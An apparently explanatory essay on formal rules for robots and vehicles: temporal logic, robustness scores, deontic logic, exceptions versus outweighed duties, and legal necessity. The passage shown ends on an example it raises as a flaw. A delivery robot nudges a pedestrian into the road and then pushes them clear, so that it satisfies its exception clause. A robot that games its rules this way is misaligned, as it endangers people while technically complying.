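# Exceptions, defeasible norms and minimum-violation planning over temporal-logic rules

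## Rules over trajectories and the example of a justified push

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Engineers use it to write computer-checkable rules for robots, vehicles and software, such as "never exceed the reduced speed in this zone" or "eventually reach the checkpoint". Sometimes the right thing to do is to break such a rule. "Never push a person" is a sensible rule for a robot, but pushing someone out of the path of a car seems justified. To handle such cases, some researchers write exceptions into the rule or let other rules override it. Others assign a penalty to each violation, rank the rules by priority, or build planners and learned policies that break the rules as little as possible. These methods come from control engineering, computer science and deontic logic (the logic of obligation), and they may not all capture the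 same thing.

Rules can conflict in ordinary driving. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook suggests a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked in a lane with such a line, and the lane is too narrow for two cars and the gap, an autonomous vehicle behind it has to break one of the two rules to get past.

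### Trajectories and linear temporal logic

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions of an agent and its surroundings over time. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, model a vehicle with the equation $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, in which the next state depends on the present state $x_k$ and the present input $u_k$, such as steering or braking. The starting state and the inputs determine the rest of the trajectory, so planning means choosing the inputs. For a robot near a person, the state would include the positions and speeds of both, and the force the robot exerts on the person.

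Rules can usually be checked without the full state. We label each state with the simple statements that are true in it, such as "the light is green", which turns the trajectory into a sequence of labels. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed as a specification language in 1977, is true or false of one such sequence. LTL has "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", plus operators for time. Suppose a robot moves at steps 0, 1 and 2, arrives at a door at step 3, and stays there for good without moving.

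- Next, $X p$, is true when $p$ holds at the following step. "Next, at the door" is false at step 0 and true at step 2.
- Always, $G p$, is true when $p$ holds now and at every later step. "Always moving" is false at step 0, since the robot stops at step 3.
- Eventually, $F p$, is true when $p$ holds now or at some later step. "Eventually at the door" is true at step 0.
- Until, $p \, U \, q$, is true when $q$ holds at some step and $p$ holds at every step before it. "Moving until at the door" is true at step 0, because the robot moves at steps 0, 1 and 2 and is at the door at step 3.

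"Eventually $p$" is the same as "true until $p$", and "always $p$" is the same as "not eventually not $p$", so next and until suffice to define the others. A ban on pushing becomes $G \neg \mathit{push}$, "always, no push". The speed rule above becomes $G(\mathit{zone} \rightarrow v \le v_{\mathit{reduced}})$. (One trap for readers of this literature: an "obligation formula" in LTL is a technical class, formulas of the shape "always $p$ or eventually $q$", and has nothing to do with duties.)

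An LTL formula is either true or false of a trajectory. For example, $G \neg \mathit{push}$ is false whether a robot shoves someone slightly or knocks them down. Halder and colleagues regard this as a handicap for motion planning, where the search for a good trajectory needs a number to optimize. Planners that use LTL therefore usually add a separate measure of violation.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

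Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Its basic statements, called predicates, compare a real-valued quantity with a threshold, such as "force ≤ 20". Its temporal operators can carry a time window, so $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment from $a$ to $b$". A typical formula, from Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, requires the absolute value of an electrical signal always to stay below 6 and, whenever a trigger fires, to drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300.

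The number itself came slightly later, in Fainekos and Pappas (2009), *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They compare two signals that both satisfy the requirement that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal only just satisfies it, and a little noise is enough to make it fail, but the yes-or-no verdict is the same for both. Fainekos and Pappas measure how large a disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict flips. This is hard to compute exactly, so they estimate it by working up through the formula piece by piece. They did this for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and the same method gives the standard robustness of an STL formula. Positive robustness means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and negative robustness means that it violates it. Zero is inconclusive because the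 trajectory is then exactly on the boundary.

The table follows the version of the rules in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) and applies them to a robot hand resting on someone's shoulder, with successive force readings of 5, 12 and 8 newtons.

| Piece of formula | Rule | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| force ≤ 20 | threshold minus value | 15, 8, 12 at the three readings |
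| force ≥ 10 | value minus threshold | −5, 2, −2 at the three readings |
| always (force ≤ 20) | minimum over time | min(15, 8, 12) = 8 |
| eventually (force ≥ 10) | maximum over time | max(−5, 2, −2) = 2 |
| both of the last two | minimum of the parts | min(8, 2) = 2 |
| either of the last two | maximum of the parts | max(8, 2) = 8 |
| not always (force ≤ 20) | change of sign | −8 |

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as a long "and" over time and "eventually" as a long "or", which is why "always" takes the minimum margin and "eventually" the maximum. "Until" combines the two. For each moment at which the second condition might take over, the value is the smaller of that condition's margin at that moment and the first condition's worst margin up to then. The margin of "until" is the largest of these values. With the readings above, "force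 ≤ 20 until force ≥ 10" has a margin of 2, from the second reading.

A minimum over time keeps only the worst instant, so a 150-newton jolt lasting a tenth of a second scores the same as a steady 150-newton shove. Halder and colleagues list alternatives that average or accumulate over time for this sort of reason. The "or" rule, which takes the maximum, can also be too cautious. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and has to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. It could drift by anything less than 2 in either direction and still comply, but the rule gives a robustness of only 1.

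### Obligation, prohibition and permission

The formulas so far only describe trajectories, whereas a norm says what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. One of these three notions is enough to define the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) takes obligation as basic, as most authors do. If $O p$ means "it is obligatory that $p$", then $p$ is forbidden when $O \neg p$ holds and permitted when it does not. For example, pushing is forbidden if there is an obligation not to push, and permitted if there is no such obligation.

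The definitions copy those of necessity and possibility almost word for word, but whatever is necessary is also true, while something obligatory may be false because people fail to do it. If a motor physically cannot deliver more than 20 newtons, that limit is a constraint, and no sequence of commands will make the robot exceed it. A norm against exceeding 20 newtons leaves the excess possible and marks it as a violation. *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken's survey of deontic logic and its uses in computing, gives the example of a library database. Readers ought to return books within three weeks, and the database should be able to record that somebody has not. The survey contrasts this with access rules that a computer system physically enforces. (A shield, which blocks or replaces a learned policy's forbidden actions, makes a norm more like these enforced rules.) An early proposal by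 the logician Alan Ross Anderson defines obligation in terms of violation: $p$ is obligatory when, necessarily, if $p$ is false then a violation has occurred.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, doubts that a temporal logic can express a rule that can be broken without contradiction. If we translate "A is forbidden" as "always not A" and A then happens, the two statements contradict each other. Their conjunction, $G \neg A \wedge A$, is false on every trajectory, so any further rule that begins "if this prohibition has been violated, then ..." can never apply. His example is a fictional privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, and forbids collecting medical information unless collecting personal information is permitted.

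Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the paradox comes from translating "permitted" as "will eventually happen", which means something different. They use LTL formulas to sort trajectories into compliant and violating ones, with an intermediate class for violations that the agent later compensates for, rather than to assert the norm as a fact about the trajectory. Their formulas for the privacy act do this without paradox.

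The reply succeeds on the narrow point, but it relies on reasoning done outside the logic. The clause on medical information depends on what is *permitted*, and the formulas do not express permission. They use "the court has authorised it" instead. That is the correct reading of this act, but a person did that legal reasoning before the logic was applied. Still, a planner only needs a formula to sort trajectories into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, and on this view a violation is an ordinary fact about a trajectory.

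Sometimes every available trajectory violates at least one rule. Standard deontic logic rules out direct conflicts of duty with an axiom that if $p$ is obligatory, its opposite is not. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, build on a weaker system by Brian Chellas, in which the same thing can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. They do so because an autonomous system may be unable to comply fully, and they think it should then choose the lesser evil.

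### A push in front of a car

In this illustration with invented numbers, a robot stands next to a person in the road. A car will hit the person in 1.2 seconds unless something changes. The robot has two rules.

Rule 1 forbids applying more than 20 newtons to a person at any time, written in STL as $G(\mathit{force} \le 20)$. It prohibits a type of act, whatever the results. The 20-newton threshold also defines what counts as a push. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent (2026)*, a thesis on norm-following agents, separates constitutive norms, which fix what counts as what, from regulative norms, which oblige, forbid or permit. "More than 20 newtons on a person counts as a push" is a constitutive norm, "do not push people" is a regulative norm, and the formula contains both.

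Rule 2 requires that no vehicle strike a person. It has a violation measure, a non-negative number that describes how badly a trajectory breaks the rule and is zero if the trajectory fully complies. Here the measure is the car's speed at impact.

The robot can wait, push or tackle, and it has time for only one of these. The robustness of rule 1 is the minimum over time of 20 minus the force, which equals 20 minus the peak force. This gives 20 − 0 = 20 for waiting, 20 − 150 = −130 for pushing and 20 − 400 = −380 for tackling.

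| Option | Peak force on the person | What the car does | Robustness of rule 1 | Violation of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 N | hits the person at 8 m/s | 20 | 8 m/s |
| Push | 150 N | misses | −130 | 0 |
| Tackle | 400 N | misses | −380 | 0 |

Waiting breaks only rule 2, and pushing or tackling breaks only rule 1, so the formula "rule 1 and rule 2" is false on every trajectory the robot can produce. The solvers that Smith and Leahy compare return either a path for each robot or a report that the problem is infeasible. A planner that accepts only full satisfaction would have to report infeasibility here. If the robot stands still whenever its planner finds no path, the result is the same as waiting, and the car hits the person at 8 metres per second.

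A weaker requirement is to choose the trajectory with the highest robustness, even if that robustness is negative. Let the robustness of rule 2 be minus the impact speed in metres per second. The robustness of rules joined by "and" is the minimum of their individual values, so with force measured in newtons, waiting scores −8, pushing −130 and tackling −380, and the robot waits. With force measured in kilonewtons, pushing scores −0.13 and waiting still scores −8, so the robot pushes. The unit changes the choice because the minimum compares force directly with speed. A minimum-violation planner picks the trajectory that breaks the rules least by stated weights or priorities, so someone at least has to make that comparison openly.

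Most people would presumably want the robot to push, but not to tackle when a push is enough. They would also want rule 1 to apply again a minute later, when the car has gone. Finding numbers that produce this behaviour is fairly easy, but it is harder to say what they would mean. They could mean that the robot justifiably violates rule 1 when it pushes, or that rule 1, properly understood, never forbade that push.

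## Four ways a prohibition can give way: exception, outweighing, cancellation and excuse

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish a justified breach of a norm from an act that the norm never forbade. They also recognise cases in which the person pushed had agreed to it, and cases in which the push was wrong but nobody is to blame. The following four questions, asked in order, separate these cases.

1. Does the norm cover this kind of push in these circumstances? If not, there is an exception, a condition under which the norm does not forbid what it otherwise forbids.
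2. Has something removed the duty not to push, such as the person's consent? If so, it is a cancelled duty and has no force in this case.
3. Does a stronger duty favour pushing? If so, it outweighs the duty not to push, and the push is right. The weaker duty still counts against it.
4. If the push was wrong, does the agent have an excuse, such as a mistake that anyone might have made? If so, the push is still wrong, but the agent is not to blame.

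| Relation | Variant of the push | Duty not to push | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | The rule includes the words "except to move someone out of a vehicle's path", and a car is coming | None, because the rule does not cover this push | Permissible |
| Cancellation | A rugby player has asked the robot to tackle her in training | None, because she has consented | Permissible |
| Outweighing | The rule has no exception, and a car is coming | In force, but weaker than the duty to save the person | Right |
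| Excuse | A sensor fault that nobody could have foreseen shows a car where there is none | In force, and nothing outweighs it | Wrong, but nobody is to blame |

With the exception and with outweighing, the robot exerts the same 150 newtons on the same person in front of the same car. A recording of the two trajectories would show no difference. The difference lies in the norms, and in practice it matters mostly for what someone owes the person afterwards. (Few people would blame a robot for anything, so in the last row the question is whether to blame whoever built or operated it.)

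### Outweighed duties

The classic account of outweighing comes from Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and you could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Most people would break it. Ross explains this by saying that you have two duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that the second is more of a duty in this situation. A utilitarian would instead say that helping produces more good.

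Ross calls each of these a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be your actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologises for the name, because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may prove false, whereas he means a real feature of the act. Many philosophers now say "pro tanto duty" instead. His provisional list consists of keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others. He regards the duty not to injure as more binding than the duty to do good, since in general we should not kill one person to keep another alive.

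The push in front of the car tends to be wrong because it may injure someone, and tends to be right because it is a rescue. Ross compares such tendencies to physical forces. Gravity still pulls on a body when a stronger force moves it the other way. But physicists have a formula for adding forces, and Ross knows of no principle for adding up duties. He likens the overall verdict to judging the beauty of a whole poem, and thinks it is never more than a probable opinion. He also denies that a tiny gain is enough to outweigh a duty. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another, he thinks we should keep it.

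Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, makes a similar distinction for rights. She calls a right that one person holds against another a claim. You infringe a claim if you do not give its holder what they have a claim to, and you violate it if you infringe it when you ought not to. A parent who takes a sick child to hospital across a neighbour's land infringes the neighbour's claim but does not violate it. Engineers call any breach of a rule a violation, so their "minimum violation" would be minimum infringement in Thomson's terms.

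### Exceptions inside the norm

Other philosophers defend specificationism, the view that nobody ever has good reason to infringe a right, because a full statement of the right already contains its exceptions. Shafer-Landau's *Specifying Absolute Rights* argues for it with an example from Joel Feinberg. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. Four statements about this case each seem true but contradict one another.

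1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without permission.
4. But it is permissible for the hiker to use it.

Ross would reject the step from 2 to 3, because a prima facie duty does not settle what is permissible. Thomson also accepts that the owner has a claim and that the hiker may break in. Shafer-Landau gives up statement 1 as it stands. On his view, the owner has an absolute right, but it is narrower than we thought and never covered emergencies like this one. Similarly, "never push a person" would be short for a longer rule, which the robot does not break when it pushes someone out of a car's path. Henry Richardson proposed a related method for practical ethics in 1990. When two general norms conflict, we make one of them more specific by adding clauses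 about who, when, why or by what means, until it is clear what to do.

One objection is that nobody has ever written out a right in full. Shafer-Landau replies that this may be impossible, but that we can know most of what a right contains without knowing all of it. This reply works better for people than for software, because a person in an unforeseen emergency can recognise an exception that nobody has put into words, whereas a formula contains only the exceptions that somebody wrote into it.

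Thomson objects that specificationists must first work out when a push is permissible and then tailor the rule to fit, so the rule cannot explain why the push is permissible. Shafer-Landau answers that there may be only a few recurring kinds of exception, and that hard cases force every moral theorist to revise principles. He also concedes that deciding which exceptions a right contains is the same problem as weighing conflicting rights. Specificationism therefore still requires weighing but puts the result into the norm, and a specificationist and a follower of Ross can agree about every act.

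### Consent and cancelled duties

The rugby player's case is different because nobody has to weigh anything. On Thomson's account, consent gives the other person a "privilege" to do the act, and the person who consents no longer has a claim against it. Consent obtained by coercion or fraud gives no privilege. If the club tricked the player into training with the robot, she would still have her claim.

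Cancellation differs from outweighing in how it responds to a stricter norm. If we decided that pushing people is twice as bad as we had believed, that could change the verdict on a push that prevents only a minor injury, but not on the rugby tackle, because the player has removed the duty altogether.

The distinction between cancellation and exception is less sharp, since we could write "except with the person's consent" into the rule. But the player can give or withdraw permission by what she says, while an exception for oncoming vehicles depends on the traffic, whatever the person in the road has said.

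The philosopher John Pollock made a parallel distinction for reasons to believe something. An object's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason for the opposite conclusion, such as a reliable witness's report that the object is white. An *undercutting defeater* breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. If a red lamp is shining on the object, it would look red whatever its colour, so its looking red is no longer much evidence that it is red, but the lamp is not evidence that it is some other colour.

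An oncoming car works like a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason in favour of pushing. Consent works like an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason against pushing without being a reason to push. Logics in which some rules can defeat others often use both kinds of defeat. Exceptions and excuses fit this distinction less neatly. If an exception puts the push outside the prohibition's scope, there was never a reason against it to defeat, and an excuse does not change the conclusion that the push was wrong. Moral reasons also differ from evidence, because we can forget about a piece of evidence once we have good grounds to set it aside, but an outweighed duty may leave us owing something to a person.

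### What is owed afterwards

Philosophers call what is left over "moral residue". Ross already noticed it, writing that when we rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress, we feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and have a duty to make it up somehow to the person we let down.

Thomson uses the residue as evidence that the neighbour's claim still held during the emergency. If the parent with the sick child crosses an empty meadow and does no damage, the parent owes the neighbour nothing. But if the shortest way runs over plantings that the neighbour relies on to live, the parent should ask first if there is time, and otherwise pay for at least part of the damage. These duties would be hard to explain if the emergency meant that the neighbour had no claim.

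Part of this "residue" arises before the act. In another of Thomson's examples, a manufacturer has promised 100 widgets to each of two companies and then finds it can make only 100. One company would lose $1,000 without its widgets and the other $800. The manufacturer may deliver to the first and buy a release from the second, but it has to try to reach an arrangement with both, even if it is not at fault. A robot with thirty seconds to spare instead of 1.2 would presumably have a similar duty to warn the person or ask them to move.

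Two American court cases about storms seem to show different ways a prohibition can give way, but they may be compatible. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, as Thomson retells it, a shipowner kept his ship at a dock after the agreed time because leaving would have risked losing it, and the waves slammed the ship against the dock. The court found that he had acted prudently and still had to pay for the damage, which looks like outweighing. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, describe *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a family tied their boat to a stranger's dock and the dock owner's employee untied it. The storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity justified the entry and that it was not trespass, which looks like an exception. Thomson argues separately that people sometimes have claims they may not enforce. For example, it would be appalling for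 the neighbour to threaten to shoot the parent who crosses the land. A dock owner could likewise have a claim to payment for damage and still have no right to cast off the boat.

Bernard Williams drew a stronger conclusion from residue in his 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency". Thomson attributes the argument to him and to Ruth Marcus. Someone who rightly keeps one of two conflicting promises may still appropriately feel remorse or guilt about breaking the other, and may have to make amends. This seems to show that the person really ought to have kept both. If so, the logic of obligation has to change. Suppose $O a$ and $O b$ both hold, but the agent cannot do both $a$ and $b$. A standard rule called agglomeration then gives $O(a \wedge b)$. If "ought" implies "can", the agent can do both, which is a contradiction. Williams avoids it by rejecting agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency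 and the Logic of Ought*, finds this too crude and makes the rule depend on whether the agent can do both.

Thomson replies that we do not need two conflicting oughts to explain the residue. The person who received the second promise had a claim that the promisor did not meet, which is enough to explain why amends may be due. She also thinks that guilt is clearly appropriate only where there was some fault, such as not trying to negotiate a release or now refusing to pay for a loss. A blameless promisor may feel deep regret, which is different from guilt. Fives (2024) likewise argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Thomson and Fives seem right to measure the residue by the person's claim and loss rather than by the agent's feelings, and this measure can also be applied to robots.

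Philippa Foot doubted even the duty to compensate. If she misses an appointment because she stopped to help an accident victim, she says she is sorry, but she does not apologise or owe restitution. Thomson finds this cavalier, because it lets Foot make other people bear the burden of her altruism.

Shafer-Landau also attacks the link between infringement and compensation. A driver who fills up at a petrol station owes money without having infringed any right, and someone who runs across a lawn to save a drowning child owes nothing, although on Thomson's view they have infringed one. The lawn example poses little problem for Thomson, who requires compensation only where there is a loss. The petrol example is weaker than it looks, because the driver owes the price of a purchase and not damages. Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* also defends Thomson's view against Shafer-Landau. Shafer-Landau's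 better argument is that the considerations a specificationist weighs in drawing up a right still apply afterwards, and can explain why the hiker should pay for the furniture. That is true, but the specificationist then has to keep a record of those considerations alongside the finished rule, because a robot could not work out from the exception clause alone that it owed anybody anything.

Suppose the push breaks the person's wrist. If rule 1 had an exception, the robot's owner owes nothing under rule 1, though other norms may require help. If a stronger duty outweighed rule 1, the owner owes at least an explanation and perhaps a share of the medical costs. The case for paying is weaker here than in Thomson's examples, because the robot saved the life of the person it injured. It would be stronger if the robot had knocked over a bystander on the way. The rugby player can claim nothing if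 the tackle stayed within what she agreed to. Someone pushed because of a phantom car was hurt for no reason, so an apology and compensation seem due even if nobody is to blame.

### Necessity in law

Criminal law has a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the conditions in Florida's standard jury instructions:

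- The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger, and had not intentionally caused it.
- The danger threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
- The harm was real and imminent.
- There was no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
- The defendant committed the offence in order to avoid the danger.
- The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

The 150-newton push meets these conditions, but the 400-newton tackle does not, because a push would have been enough. Even a push does not meet them if the car is far enough away that a shout would work.

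The law of self-defence is similar. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) identifies two main principles in US law: a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportional response. People may also use force to defend someone else. Force used too early, or after the danger has passed, does not qualify. But necessity is the closer model, because self-defence normally concerns force against the source of the threat, and the robot pushes the person it is protecting.

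Both defences refer to what the defendant reasonably *believed*, so a court might treat a push as justified even if the car that prompted it was not there. Ross would call the push wrong. In his view, if full knowledge would have shown that my duty was to do something else, then that was the right act, and I am merely not to blame for what I did. Distinguishing a false alarm from a real rescue matters more than the label, because the two call for different responses afterwards.

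A defendant who pleads necessity admits the offence and argues that there was no reasonable alternative. The plea has the structure of outweighing. Traffic law also contains exceptions that narrow a rule's scope. Texas requires drivers to stay within a single lane "as nearly as practical", and in *Leming v. Texas* the court explained that a driver who prudently swerves around a fallen branch or a stray cyclist commits no offence and so needs no defence.

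D'Amato and colleagues point out that the condition about causing the danger matters for whether the defence succeeds in court, but not for what a vehicle should do in the moment. A vehicle that created the danger should still break a traffic rule to avoid hitting someone, even if its maker cannot plead necessity later.

### Exceptional driving

D'Amato, the engineer J. Christian Gerdes and their colleagues turn these legal ideas into rules for automated vehicles. They start from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. This duty can conflict with the traffic code, for example when a vehicle can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a line that the code forbids it to cross. Their principles are as follows.

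- Principle 0: the vehicle keeps its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: the vehicle may set aside a provision of the traffic code if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the code would do more harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty of care to anyone else.
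- Principle 2A: otherwise, the vehicle obeys explicit traffic rules.
- Principle 2B: where a rule calls for judgement, the vehicle may choose a manoeuvre that helps traffic to move, provided that the risk is not unreasonable.

In the Singapore example, no collision is imminent and the ban on crossing the double white line is explicit. Under Principle 2A, the vehicle would therefore stay on its own side of the line, even if it had to wait behind the parked car.

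To apply the principles, the planner needs a minimum distance from each road user that satisfies the duty of care. The distance depends on things like speed and road surface. When the planner predicts a collision, it relaxes its requirements step by step:

1. It looks for a trajectory that avoids the collision, keeps the minimum distance from everyone and obeys the traffic code.
2. If there is none, it may come closer than the minimum distance to the person it is about to hit, but still obeys the code.
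3. If that fails, it may break the code. It must still keep its distance from everyone else, and by the end of the trajectory it must be able to comply with the code again or reach a safe state.
4. If that fails too, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the collision, still keeping its distance from everyone else.

Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and braking in the lane would not prevent a collision. If the other lane is empty, the vehicle reaches step 3, crosses the line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If a car is coming the other way, step 3 is not available, so the vehicle stays in its lane, brakes as hard as possible and hits the pedestrian.

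The second verdict would be the same if swerving meant only a scrape with the oncoming car, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, regardless of severity. This means the vehicle does not need to predict injuries or compare people's lives, and they defend it partly by citing an earlier paper in which Thomson argued that one may not violate a person's rights to produce a better outcome. But it makes the duty of care to third parties absolute, while the traffic code can give way. A robot under Principle 0 could push the person in the road, since only that person's safety is at stake, but it could not knock over a bystander to reach them, even if the bystander would only be bruised. Ross would compare the bruise with the death, and in that case he seems to be right.

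### What a formal account should reproduce

- The robot pushes when the car is coming but does not tackle, and rule 1 applies again once the danger has passed.
- If there is time for something milder, such as a warning, the robot tries that first.
- After a push that a stronger duty justified, the account still shows that the robot infringed a claim, so that someone can explain or compensate. After a tackle with consent, it shows no infringement.
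- Making the rule stricter can reverse the verdict when another duty outweighs it, but makes no difference when the person has validly consented. The person can withdraw consent, and consent obtained by threats or deception does not count.
- A push in response to a phantom car counts as wrong, and whether anyone is to blame is a separate question.
- If the robot caused the danger, this affects what its owner owes later, but does not stop the robot from rescuing the person now.

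## Exceptions written into the temporal-logic formula

The most direct way to let the robot push someone out of a car's path is to rewrite rule 1 so that it does not cover that push. "Always, no push", $G \neg \mathit{push}$, becomes "always, if push then exempt":

$$G(\mathit{push} \rightarrow \mathit{exempt})$$

The label *exempt* is true in any state where the exception applies. Since "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, $G(\mathit{push} \rightarrow \mathit{exempt})$ means that at every moment the robot is either not pushing or exempt. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) puts exceptions to the left of the arrow instead. It splits each traffic rule into an assumption, which describes when the rule applies and includes the exceptions, and a conclusion, which describes the legal behaviour. For the robot this gives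 $G(\neg \mathit{exempt} \rightarrow \neg \mathit{push})$, which is true of exactly the same trajectories.

Suppose the robot is exempt whenever a car will hit the person within 1.5 seconds unless the robot does something. The car in the example is 1.2 seconds away, so the exemption holds with a margin of 0.3 seconds. By the rules for "or" and "always", the robustness of the new rule is

$$\min_t \max(20 - \mathit{force}_t,\; e_t)$$

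where $e_t$ is the exemption margin at time $t$. At the moment of the push this is max(−130, 0.3) = 0.3. At every other moment the force is zero and the value is at least 20, so the whole trajectory scores 0.3.

| Option | 20 − peak force | Exemption margin at that moment | Robustness with the exception | Robustness if the exception also caps force at 200 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | at most 1.5 | 20 | 20 |
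| Push | −130 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tackle | −380 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −200 |

The rewritten rule removes the deadlock because pushing now satisfies both rules. A planner that accepts only plans that satisfy every rule can therefore return one. Because the formula evaluates the exemption at every moment, the ban applies again as soon as the car has gone.

But the tackle scores the same as the push. The score is the larger of the two numbers, so once the exemption holds, the force no longer matters. To keep the force proportionate, we have to write a limit into the exception, for example $G(\mathit{force} \le 20 \vee (\mathit{exempt} \wedge \mathit{force} \le 200))$. The tackle then scores max(−380, min(0.3, −200)) = −200 and violates the rule. A fixed limit is crude, though, because the rule still allows 200 newtons when 60 would be enough to move a child. A rule of "no more force than necessary"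 requires a comparison with pushes that the robot did not make.

The maximum also compares newtons with seconds. With the exemption margin in seconds, rule 1 alone ranks waiting above pushing, with scores of 20 and 0.3. In milliseconds the margin is 300, so the push is no longer the worst moment of its trajectory and all three options score 20. We could first divide each margin by a typical value, say 20 newtons and 1.5 seconds, which gives 1 for waiting and 0.2 for pushing, but somebody has to choose those values.

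Making the ban stricter has no effect on an exempt push. If we lower the threshold from 20 newtons to 10, the push still scores 0.3. In this respect an exception clause is like consent, and unlike a stronger duty that outweighs a weaker one. We could add consent to the same list, as $\mathit{push} \rightarrow (\mathit{exempt} \vee \mathit{consent})$, and the formula would apply to the rugby player and the person in the road in the same way.

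### What would have happened otherwise

The exemption depends on whether the car would otherwise have struck the person, which cannot be determined from the trajectory that occurred. After the push, the trajectory contains a person at the side of the road and a car driving through an empty space, and it would look the same if the driver had been about to swerve anyway. LTL and STL formulas are true or false of one trajectory at a time, so the label *exempt* has to come from another source.

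One source of the exemption margin is a predictive model. Starting from the present state $x_k$, the planner repeatedly applies the equation $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$ with the input "do nothing" and notes when, if ever, the car reaches the person. The margin is 1.5 seconds minus that time. It depends only on the present state, so an STL formula can use it like any other quantity. The hard part is then building an $f$ that predicts what the driver will do.

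Whether the formula is true also depends on who computes the label. If a sensor fault makes the robot detect a car that is not there, the robot's label exempts the push and makes the formula true. An investigator with better data would compute a different label and find the same formula false, so a false alarm appears as a violation only if someone recomputes the labels later.

The other source is a branching-time logic, which describes all the ways events could go from a given moment. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) uses dominance act utilitarianism, a logic of this kind developed by the philosopher John Horty. It represents time as a tree, in which a *history* is one complete branch. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent takes it. An agent *sees to it that* something happens if it happens in every history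 the agent's action leaves open. A stricter, "deliberative" version also requires that it fail to happen in some history available at that moment, which excludes outcomes that were inevitable.

With these definitions we can write down the missing condition, which is that the car hits the person in every history that waiting leaves open. This is stronger than the deliberative condition. If the driver might swerve, the robot that pushes still deliberately sees to it that the car misses the person, since the car hits them in some other history. But the new condition fails, because the car might also have missed them if the robot had waited.

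The same logic derives obligations. Every history has a value, and one action dominates another if it is preferable whatever the other agents do. An agent ought to see to it that something happens if every undominated action guarantees it. Suppose the histories have these invented values:

| Robot's action | Driver carries on | Driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 |
| Push | 9 | 9 |
| Tackle | 5 | 5 |

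If the driver cannot swerve, only the first column matters. Pushing then dominates the other two actions, so the robot ought to push. If the driver can swerve, pushing dominates tackling but not waiting, because waiting is better in the second column. The robot then ought not to tackle, and it may push but has no obligation to. Because dominance ignores probabilities, this holds even if the chance of a swerve is one in a million, which seems too weak a requirement for a rescue.

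Such a logic is more complicated than LTL, but reasoning in it can be partly automated. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's follow-up, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), gives algorithms that determine whether a system has a given obligation. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) provides the first proof-search procedures guaranteed to finish for a related family of multi-agent logics. ("STIT" is short for "sees to it that".) For several versions with temporal operators, it was still an open question whether any such procedure exists.

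### Dangers that the robot creates

A delivery robot is forbidden to push a person unless a car is about to hit them. Someone is blocking its way along a narrow pavement. The robot edges forward without touching them until they step back into the road, then pushes them clear of the next car and drives on. This behaviour satisfies $G(\mathit{push} \rightarrow \mathit{exempt})$, even though the robot caused the danger that made the push exempt.

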